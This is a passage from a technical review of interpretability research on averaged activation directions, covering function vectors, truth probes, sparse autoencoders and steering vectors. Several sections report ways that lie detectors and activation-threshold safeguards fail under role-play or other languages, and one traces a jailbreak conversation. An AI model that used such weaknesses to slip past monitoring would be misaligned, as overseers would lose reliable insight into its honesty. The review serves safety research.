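When a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", some attention heads carry information about which task it is. Researchers add up the outputs of these heads to get a function vector, which they can use to make the model perform the task on other prompts. Adler and colleagues found that function vectors made from heads with a large deviation from the mean field worked about as well as the usual ones.

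In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a function vector depends on how the prompt presents the task. They used seven tasks, including antonyms, synonyms and past tenses, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple choice in English. They compared two ways of choosing heads in four models, using 50 prompts for each combination of task and format.

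The researchers chose heads for function vectors by their causal effect. They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the task was no longer recognisable, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. For what they call concept vectors, they instead compared each head's outputs across all pairs of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same task, whatever the format. The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models.

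Function vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so they reflected the format far more than the task. Concept vectors grouped by task instead, although format still had some effect. Function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word, so the letter answers that multiple-choice prompts require don't fully explain the difference.

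For steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one task followed by two of English-to-French translation, and tried to steer the model back to the first task. In one case, the first task was antonyms and the last word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the token whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

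| Format used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts produced French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that precedes an answer letter. Each vector was averaged over 50 prompts of the same format, so averaging didn't remove the format. The concept vectors pushed the model towards the right English word in all three cases. In another experiment, concept vectors from English prompts made the model produce Spanish antonyms when the prompt contained Spanish antonyms, so they don't seem to specify a language.

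Concept vectors had little effect, however, when the prompt contained no examples of the task, so they can apparently strengthen a task that is already present but not start one. When the researchers transferred head outputs between formats, the heads that restored the right answer again included some used to build the function vectors but none used to build the concept vectors. So the part of the representation that was most stable across contexts did not contribute most to the answer. Averaging to find what contexts have in common may give researchers a good description of the task but only weak control over it.

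### One persona in 31 languages

Language is another context researchers often ignore, because they usually estimate directions from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) estimated the assistant axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. This axis is the direction given by the mean activation when the model answers as its usual assistant self minus the mean when it plays other characters.

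The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two separate estimates in English had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference. Agreement with English was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, though Chinese was an exception at 0.62. No human checked the machine translations, which may have contributed to the lower figures.

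The differences had a modest effect on steering. When the team steered the model away from its assistant persona on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the rate of harmful help was 2.1 percentage points higher with each language's own axis than with the English one. A threshold calibrated on English transferred much worse. It is part of a proposed safeguard that raises any activation falling below the threshold along the axis. The model's ordinary assistant state was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. As in the earlier example of two contexts with different baselines, a direction can remain usable in a new context even when its threshold doesn't.

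### Truth and negation

Truth probes provide an early example of a direction that fails in a new context. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers trained to separate true from false statements failed on negated versions of the same statements. Bürger and colleagues investigated this failure in 2024 and proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of activation space rather than a single line.

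The earlier decomposition of Marks and Tegmark's results shows how such a plane can explain the failure. There, the difference between true and false was $t + s$ for affirmative statements and $t - s$ for negated ones. If a probe uses the affirmative difference alone, the gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is

$$(t+s)^\top (t-s) = \lVert t \rVert^2 - \lVert s \rVert^2$$

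If $s$ is longer than $t$, this is negative and the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. If $t$ and $s$ are equally long, true and false statements get the same average score. The plane contains both $t$ and $s$, so a researcher who trains on both kinds of statement can separate $t$ from $s$ and use $t$ alone. The balanced average also leaves only $t$. In this case, the remedy for a context-dependent direction was to average over more contexts.

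How often the failure occurs probably depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that the choice of model affects generalisation to negated statements more than the choice of probe does, though its test counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, a lenient standard for a detector. The proposal fits Marks and Tegmark's observation that truth directions for opposite comparisons disagreed in the smaller LLaMA-2 model but agreed in the larger one.

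Truth and falsehood may not lie on a single axis even without negation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. On average, the cosine between the two directions was above −1, the value it would have if they were exact opposites. It was further from −1 for the probe that generalised better.

### Reversals during a conversation

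In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and changed the conversation before them. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. For each yes/no question, they supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's answer and recorded the activation on that word. They then fitted a logistic regression to distinguish factual from non-factual answers, using generic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

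To summarise the results for a set of questions $Q$, they computed a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q \in Q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a^+$ is the factual answer and $a^-$ is the non-factual one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when non-factual answers do. A conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged, so a baseline shift like the one that upset the threshold for the assistant axis can't by itself make the margin negative.

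Lampinen and colleagues first tested the probe on a prompt in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two deliberately wrong answers. Accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. The probe may therefore have been measuring which answer the model was expected to give rather than factuality. They refitted it with opposite-day versions of the questions in the training data, so that it had to rank factual answers higher whether or not the model was supposed to give them. They used this version for their main experiments.

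Next they replayed two conversations, neither of which Gemma had written. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each conversation, the margin for generic questions was roughly preserved. On questions about the conversation's topic it became negative. The model's own answers followed the same pattern:

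| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The reversal began about a third of the way through the model's layers, where a probe could first detect factuality, and continued through the later layers. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. A test set of generic questions would not have revealed the reversal at all, even in the middle of the chakras conversation, and averaging the probe's results over mostly generic questions would have hidden most of it.

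Fiction had much less effect when the prompt clearly presented it as fiction. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for related questions barely changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but far smaller than that of the conversations. So content alone doesn't explain the reversal, and it seems to matter that the model has been speaking as the character. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier statements about chakras moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

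To steer the model's answers, the researchers needed a direction that acts before the answer exists, so they fitted a new one on the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". It had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. Because this direction came from a different token position, the experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction itself influences the model's answers. The study also covered only a few conversations.

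### Did the probe ever track truth?

The reversal could mean that the model's representation of truth changed during the conversation, or that the probe had been measuring something else all along, such as which answer the model was likely to give or what its current character would believe. In ordinary use, the model answers as a truthful assistant, so these coincide with truth and a probe can't separate them. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation over a change in the model's "beliefs".

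The opposite-day control addresses only part of this. Someone who plays the opposite game gives wrong answers but doesn't change their mind about the facts. Training on opposite day can therefore separate truth from the expected answer, but not from the character's beliefs. In the chakras conversation, the character's beliefs change as well. The refitted probe could have tracked those beliefs throughout and produced the same results. This would include the stable margin on generic facts, since the character has no unusual views about them.

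Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility more directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models, including the same Gemma 3 27B, play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models themselves generated 8,916 true and false responses. At first, true responses always followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. When the researchers also placed both responses after the same character prompt, many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to distinguish them.

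To find out what those probes did track, they built three datasets in which truth conflicted with something it usually accompanies:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt describes someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't require them to say so.
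- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. This supports the second explanation for many published truth and lie detectors, which seem to have learned a mixture of truth and features that usually occur with it.

But the models may still have a stable direction for truth. The same team trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, plus answers that conflicted with the prompt's instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true from false responses better overall than any earlier probe. In this study, a response is true if it agrees with what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and only cases where the assistant is correct are included. A single direction could therefore recover the assistant's view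 even while the model was speaking as a flat-earther.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that role-play left truth scores fairly stable. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested claims that were widely accepted at the time but are now known to be false, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. A system prompt was enough to make the model identify as the character every time, but it didn't change the truth scores of these claims much. Further training on in-character answers raised them by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Still, for all 15 historical characters, prompting favoured falsehoods the character would have believed over those they would have rejected.

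Differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to contradict the reversals in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues measured the model's own answer. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results for Llama changed little when they used the assistant's turn instead. The probes and models also differed, and a prompt that assigns a character may affect a model less than a long conversation in which it has already spoken as that character. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

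Pooling more contexts makes the direction more reliable under only one of the two explanations. If a probe has mistakenly learned a character's beliefs, training examples in which those beliefs conflict with truth can correct it, much as negated statements correct a probe trained on affirmative ones. If the representation of truth itself reverses, no fixed direction can work both before and after the conversation. The evidence from character prompts suggests that the first explanation is right, but those tests used a prompt to assign the character, not a long conversation like the one about chakras. Running the new probe from von Klinski's team on the chakras conversation, in the same Gemma model, would test the two explanations directly.

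## Does splitting features recover the separate uses?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might separate the uses that an averaged direction mixes, because a larger SAE often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Some of these narrower features match distinctions the model uses. Others appear only because they make the decomposition sparser, and telling the two kinds apart requires further tests.

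### How researchers train an SAE

An SAE approximates an activation $x$ as

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a fixed vector. The number of features, $m$, is usually several times the number of coordinates in $x$. To get the $f_i$, the SAE multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrix, the constants and the directions together to minimise

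$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

on average over a large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. The directions have length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making them longer and the $f_i$ smaller. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest values.

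This loss explains why a larger dictionary splits features. Suppose a concept has two uses, whose directions have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. A single feature halfway between them leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every example. Two features, one for each use, leave almost no error, and each example still needs only one active feature, so splitting lowers the loss if the dictionary has room.

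How much splitting reduces the error depends on how often each use occurs, though. In the earlier example of a 95% mode and a 5% mode at right angles, a single feature along the 95% mode leaves an average squared error of 0.05, so a second feature can remove at most that much. When entries are limited, training tends to favour features that reduce error more, so rare modes are likely to be among the last to get their own.

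### A documented split

In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained SAEs of several sizes on the outputs of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. With 512 features, one was active on all text in base64, a format that writes binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, there were three base64 features. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third was active on strings that encoded ordinary text, which the researchers discovered only after decoding them. With 16,384 features, there were many more base64 features.

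The split between letters and digits matches a difference in what the model predicts. The digit feature raises the probability of most base64 tokens, but that of digits much less. The researchers think this is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. Features for "the" also differ in which words they make more likely. A broad feature for "the" in mathematical text raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine-learning text does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features for "the" in different contexts.

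SAE training doesn't use the model's predictions, so these differences are independent evidence that the model treats the contexts differently. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would find an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries merge neighbouring features. If so, splitting would eventually recover every separate use.

### Splits that come from the penalty

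Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a reason to doubt that splitting features recovers separate uses. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six features would describe it fully, and a blue square would activate two of them. But a larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the sparsity penalty on a blue square falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$ with the same reconstruction. The "square" feature has then split into three, although the network represents squareness the same way each time.

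To test this in practice, they compared eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the reconstruction in some cases, which means the smaller SAE lacked that information. For instance, the 1,536-feature SAE had a feature for "make sure", and the 768-feature SAE had nothing close to it. In other cases the added feature made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already covered the same information. Some of these overlapping features resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, as the blue square would.

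They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one, to see whether narrow features break down into broader parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A judge model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be error in the second SAE or something specific to Einstein that no combination of general parts supplies.

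Every doubling of dictionary size also lowered the reconstruction error, from 2.72 at the smallest size to 1.14 at the largest, while the average number of active features per token stayed between 35 and 44. The results gave no sign of a final size, and Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Their evidence covers only two fairly small models, but the argument about combinations doesn't depend on model size. The number of pieces a concept splits into is therefore weak evidence of how many modes it has.

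### Features with holes in them

Splitting can also damage the broad feature that remains. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known. They mostly used Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs published by Google DeepMind.

In layer 3, one feature appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for the various spellings of "short" is active instead. The "short" feature's cosine with the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of the first feature's. But on "short" it is about five times as strong as the first feature usually is, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

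To check that the model uses the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature, the researchers set the feature to zero and measured how much the model still preferred S as the first letter. This changed the preference far more than zeroing any other feature did. When they removed the "starts with S" component first, zeroing the rest of the "short" feature had no significant effect. The narrow "short" feature had taken over part of the function of the broad "starts with S" feature, which the researchers call feature absorption.

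The sparsity penalty explains this too. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so an accurate description would need two active features, but only one is needed if the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE's version of the more general feature switched off whenever the more specific one was present.

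Some splits avoid this problem. In layer 0, "starts with L" split into a feature for capital L and one for lowercase l, and a researcher who uses both loses little. With absorption, the exceptions are scattered over features for individual words, and a researcher can't tell from the main feature which words are missing.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure probably understates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies the same test set-up to SAEs that learn hierarchies of features.

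A logistic regression probe classified first letters better than the best single feature in any of these SAEs did. When a general property has many specific instances, a direction fitted to all of them can therefore represent the property more completely than the feature that seems to represent it.

### Coffee, coffins and context

Even features with nearly the same description can depend on context to very different degrees. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer. A language model had written the feature labels after reading passages where each feature was active. Three of the features had labels that mentioned coffee:

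| Label | When the feature is active |
|---|---|
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | After "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | On words near a mention of coffee, such as "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | On "coffee" and related words, whatever surrounds them |

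The first feature seems to represent a position in a sentence where a drink usually comes next. Its label names what people usually drink, which reflects the text sample more than the feature.

The researchers also took five coffee features from one layer and wrote ten terms to match each one's label. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded most strongly, relative to the others, to its own list, but only two of the five did.

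Another feature, in layer 29, has the label "references to coffee" but is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Like an average, a label based on the passages where a feature is most active describes the common uses and can miss a rare one. "Coffee" is presumably much more common than "coffin" in the text sample, so the model that wrote the label may never have been given a passage containing "coffin".

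A dictionary can also fail to split uses that a person would easily separate. Ronge and colleagues found a feature whose label was about exposure to hazards and influential experiences, but it was just as active on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it removed the word there too. They chose their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such features are, but researchers should still test a feature on the same word in different contexts before relying on its label.

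### What an SAE misses by reading one token at a time

Many of the contexts that matter most, such as a role the model is playing, last for hundreds of tokens. An ordinary SAE's loss is the sum of the losses on individual tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that the active features at one position are independent of those at every other, and that the number of features needed stays the same throughout the text.

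Neither assumption fits the two models they measured. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and activations varied along more dimensions later in a text. Preliminary work by Anthropic in September 2025 also suggests that features depend on how much text came before. English paragraphs and their French translations had more active features in common in their last sentences than in their first.

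Lubana and colleagues prove that limiting the number of active features can by itself cause splitting. Suppose activations vary smoothly in $m$ independent directions around some point, and the SAE can use only $K \le m$ features at a time. If it still reconstructs the activations well, it must use different features for some neighbouring activations. With one active feature, for example, an SAE can represent points along a line but has to cover a curved surface in patches. The boundaries between patches may look like boundaries between modes even if the model's representation changes gradually.

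Researchers split Gemma-2-2B's activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, with equal energy in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the feature values of standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a similarity of about 0.54 to the fast part and 0.36 to the slow part. In stories, these features grouped tokens mainly by word, so one "and" resembled another "and" more than it resembled its neighbours in the same event. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the features suggested the wrong grammatical structure, although language models can usually work out the right one.

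Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, predicts each activation from the earlier ones, then applies a sparse decomposition to the remainder. The predicted part scored 0.75 with the slow signal, grouped tokens by event and recovered the correct sentence structure. They acknowledge that the method still assumes the remainder is independent from token to token, but their results suggest that a standard SAE is better at splitting a concept by the words that express it than by the situation in which those words occur.

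### Averaging over a turn

The turn-averaged SAEs from the preliminary comparison earlier deal with the same problem by averaging first. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give the full results. For a turn with tokens $T$, the SAE's input is the mean activation

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 features of which about 128 are active at a time.

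The main practical benefit is having fewer feature activations to read. A turn has about 128 active features at each layer, however long it is. A conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, with SAEs at four layers, therefore has about 5,000 feature activations instead of 128,000. The reduction matters most for attribution graphs, which trace how features influence later features and the output.

Der and colleagues built such a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. In the graph, the nonsense traced back to a feature for jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training), and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they instead added up ordinary per-token features over each turn, no jailbreak feature appeared, and the trace led to features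 such as "JSON". This result comes from a single conversation, and they selected the final chain by hand. They also tested the graph's predictions by changing features directly in 300 other conversations, and the predictions were somewhat less accurate for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones.

In the full results, the judge model's preference for turn-averaged features as descriptions was slightly higher, at 79.7%. The preference disappeared (50.6%) when the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, though a smaller judge model favoured the turn-averaged features either way. A separate measure, based on the similarity between feature descriptions and a summary of the turn, also favoured them, by 0.663 to 0.617.

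The turn-averaged SAE loses detail about individual tokens. When Der and colleagues used it to reconstruct them, its error was 1.8, whereas always outputting zero would give an error of 1. A feature active on a single token contributes only $1/|T|$ of its strength to the average. Turns in the training data averaged about 170 tokens, so a one-token event has about 0.6% of its original strength in $\bar x$ and competes with features that were active throughout. A false figure in an otherwise accurate answer could easily drop out of the 128. Der and colleagues also note that models sometimes store a summary of a sentence at its full stop, and a plain average gives that token no extra weight.

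Their evaluations concern whole turns, so they don't show how long an event has to last before the SAE detects it. Their nested SAE is a possible compromise. Half its features reconstruct the turn average, and the full set reconstructs each token. Its error on individual tokens was nearly as low as an ordinary SAE's (0.167 against 0.162). But when the researchers ranked its features by total activation over a turn, about 99% of the top 128 were turn-level, so someone reading only that list could still miss a brief event.

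### Reading an averaged direction through its features

An SAE can help to show what an averaged direction contains. Because $\hat x$ is a sum over features, the difference in means between examples with a concept ($P$) and without it ($N$) breaks down exactly:

$$v = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,P} - \bar f_i^{\,N}\big)\, d_i \; + \; \big(\bar e^{\,P} - \bar e^{\,N}\big)$$

Here $\bar f_i^{\,P}$ is the average activity of feature $i$ over the examples in $P$, and $\bar e^{\,P}$ is the average of the reconstruction error $x - \hat x$ over the same examples.

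A feature with strength 1 in 5% of the examples and a feature with strength 0.05 in all of them have the same average $\bar f_i$, so they contribute equally to $v$ and we can't tell them apart from $v$ alone. The SAE's feature values on individual examples show the difference, and a rare mode would look like the first feature. If the SAE has no feature for the rare mode, though, that mode may be in the error term or spread over features with unrelated labels.

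Researchers should decompose each activation with an SAE first and average the features afterwards. When Der and colleagues put turn averages through an ordinary per-token SAE, its error was 0.355, compared with 0.162 on single tokens, because an average is unlike anything in its training data. Putting $v$ itself through an SAE has a further problem, because some features are less active with the concept than without it and an SAE cannot give a feature a negative value.

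Absorption is less of a problem for $v$ than for any single feature. On "short", the "starts with S" direction comes from a different feature, but it still enters the sum. A researcher who replaced $v$ with the one feature whose label fits best would lose that direction on "short".

Der and colleagues' results for character traits show how such a list can raise doubts about a contrast. They compared answers written under instructions to flatter the user with answers written under instructions to be honest. When the turn-averaged features were ranked by the ratio of their average activity in the two sets, a feature for friendly goodbyes came first and one for agreeing with the user's statements came ninth. For instructions to invent facts, the top feature had a label about declining to make predictions, which is nearly the opposite. The list doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the contrast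 picked up something besides invention.

A list also cannot show whether the model uses two features separately. To find that out, a researcher has to change one feature at a time and compare the effects on the output, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

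## Why does an averaged steering vector move some inputs the wrong way?

A steering vector can strengthen a behaviour on average and still weaken it on a third of inputs. One possible cause is opposed modes, where the model represents the behaviour in opposite ways on different inputs. Another is a confound, where the prompts used to compute the vector differ in something besides the behaviour. The last is poor search, where the researcher adds the vector at an unsuitable layer or strength. Some evidence supports each, but most experiments can't distinguish between these causes.

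### Contrastive activation addition

Most of the evidence comes from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which takes a difference in means over pairs of multiple-choice answers. In one of Braun's examples, the behaviour is short-sightedness, and the question offers 100 dollars after a week (option A) or 10 dollars right now (option B). The researcher makes two copies of the question, ends one with "B" and the other with "A", and records the activation at that letter. Over $N$ questions, the steering vector is

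$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

where $y_i^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_i^-$ is the other one.

To test the vector, the researcher adds $\alpha v$ while the model reads a new question with no answer attached, and measures how strongly the model prefers the target answer:

$$m(x,\alpha) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before it becomes a probability. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured $m$ at seven evenly spaced strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of this line steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope for one input is

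$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, m(x,\alpha_k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2}$$

An input is anti-steerable if its slope is negative. A dataset's steerability is the average of its inputs' slopes, so it can hide negative ones. If 55% of inputs have a slope of 3 and 45% have a slope of −2, the dataset's steerability is 0.75, and the vector appears to work even though it moves almost half the inputs the wrong way.

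At small strengths, the slope is approximately

$$s(x) \approx g(x)^\top v$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises $m$ fastest. The vector $v$ is the same for every input, but $g(x)$ is not. Under opposed modes, $g(x)$ points in opposite directions along $v$ for different inputs. With a confound, $v$ has an extra component that raises $m$ on some inputs and lowers it on others. At an unsuitable layer the product may be close to zero everywhere, in which case its sign means little, and at a high strength the approximation breaks down.

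### Close to half the inputs

Tan and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence of the problem. They tested steering on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with 40 datasets, mostly about personality and attitudes relevant to AI risk. Every behaviour had some inputs with negative slopes. In several datasets with a positive average slope, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. Where steering worked poorly, the slopes often fell into two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative.

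Opposed modes would produce two clusters, but the answer format can produce them too. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the target answer so that the vector wouldn't just encode "A" versus "B". The model was still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. It favoured B on a dataset about accepting correction and A on one about a model's awareness of itself. Yes/no questions had a similar bias, more often towards "Yes". These biases explained a large part of the spread in slopes in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

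Suppose steering raises the preference for the target answer by $e$, but also raises the preference for option A by $r$, whatever A stands for. The slope is then $e + r$ when the target is A and $e - r$ when it is B. If $r$ is larger than $e$, every question whose target is B is anti-steerable. In a balanced dataset, that is half the questions, even though the average slope is still $e$, which is positive.

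Balancing the letters doesn't rule this out. It removes the letter from the average only if its effect is equally large in both halves of the data, and it doesn't control how later layers respond to the vector. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter doesn't help either, because that changes $m$ by the same amount at every steering strength, so the slope doesn't change.

Datasets that were hard to steer in Llama also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They also suggest that what people treat as one behaviour may correspond to several in the model, which would be a case of separate modes.

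### Agreement among the difference vectors

Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the individual differences that go into the average. On 36 of these datasets, again with Llama 2 7B Chat, about a third of all test inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% in one dataset to 50% in another. Writing $\Delta_i$ for the difference from one question, they measured directional agreement as the average cosine with the steering vector:

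$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i^\top v}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

Braun's longer version of the study also compares the lengths of the individual differences with the length of their mean. An individual difference was typically about twice as long as the mean in the datasets that steered best, and more than four times as long in those that steered worst. These ratios correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. Relative to their average, the lengths of the individual differences varied about equally in good and bad datasets, so Braun attributes the problem to direction.

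Effects are smaller when agreement is low partly because disagreement shortens the mean vector, and a shorter vector has a smaller effect at the same $\alpha$. But shortening a vector doesn't change the sign of a slope, so this can't explain why anti-steerable inputs are also more common when agreement is low.

Separation along the averaged line predicted success as well. To measure it, Braun projected the activations with and without the behaviour onto $v$ and computed

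$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the two sets of projections. For behaviours that steered well, the two sets hardly overlapped. For the others they overlapped heavily.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this result to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of $v$ divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 after they removed differences between datasets, so the ratio also helps predict which layer will work within one dataset. In artificial data with one known true direction, the ratio correlated closely with how well the average recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91),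 but this test couldn't show what happens when there are two true directions.

Low agreement alone doesn't show what caused it. Braun treats the letter bias as one instance of directional disagreement, and the arithmetic supports this. If the behaviour contributes $b$ to each difference and the letter contributes $a$ or $-a$, half the differences are $b + a$ and half are $b - a$. When $a$ and $b$ are at right angles and $a$ is four times as long, the differences have an average cosine similarity of 0.24 with their mean, even though the model represents the behaviour identically every time.

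Braun's comparison of prompt formats also shows that an averaged vector can move many inputs the wrong way even when the differences it averages agree closely. In the formats that relied on instructions without an appended answer, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs usually gave nearly the same vector as the full set. Yet for every format, between 29% and 43% of test inputs moved the wrong way. The agreement may have come from the instruction itself, since repeating it in every pair adds the same difference each time, whether or not that difference has much to do with the behaviour.

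The formats also failed on different inputs. Their success was highly correlated across datasets but much less correlated across individual inputs, where the vector from worked examples was negatively correlated with several others. If the failures came only from a fixed group of inputs with an opposite mode, the same inputs should fail with every vector. At least some failures therefore seem to depend on the prompts used to build the vector.

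### Concept granularity

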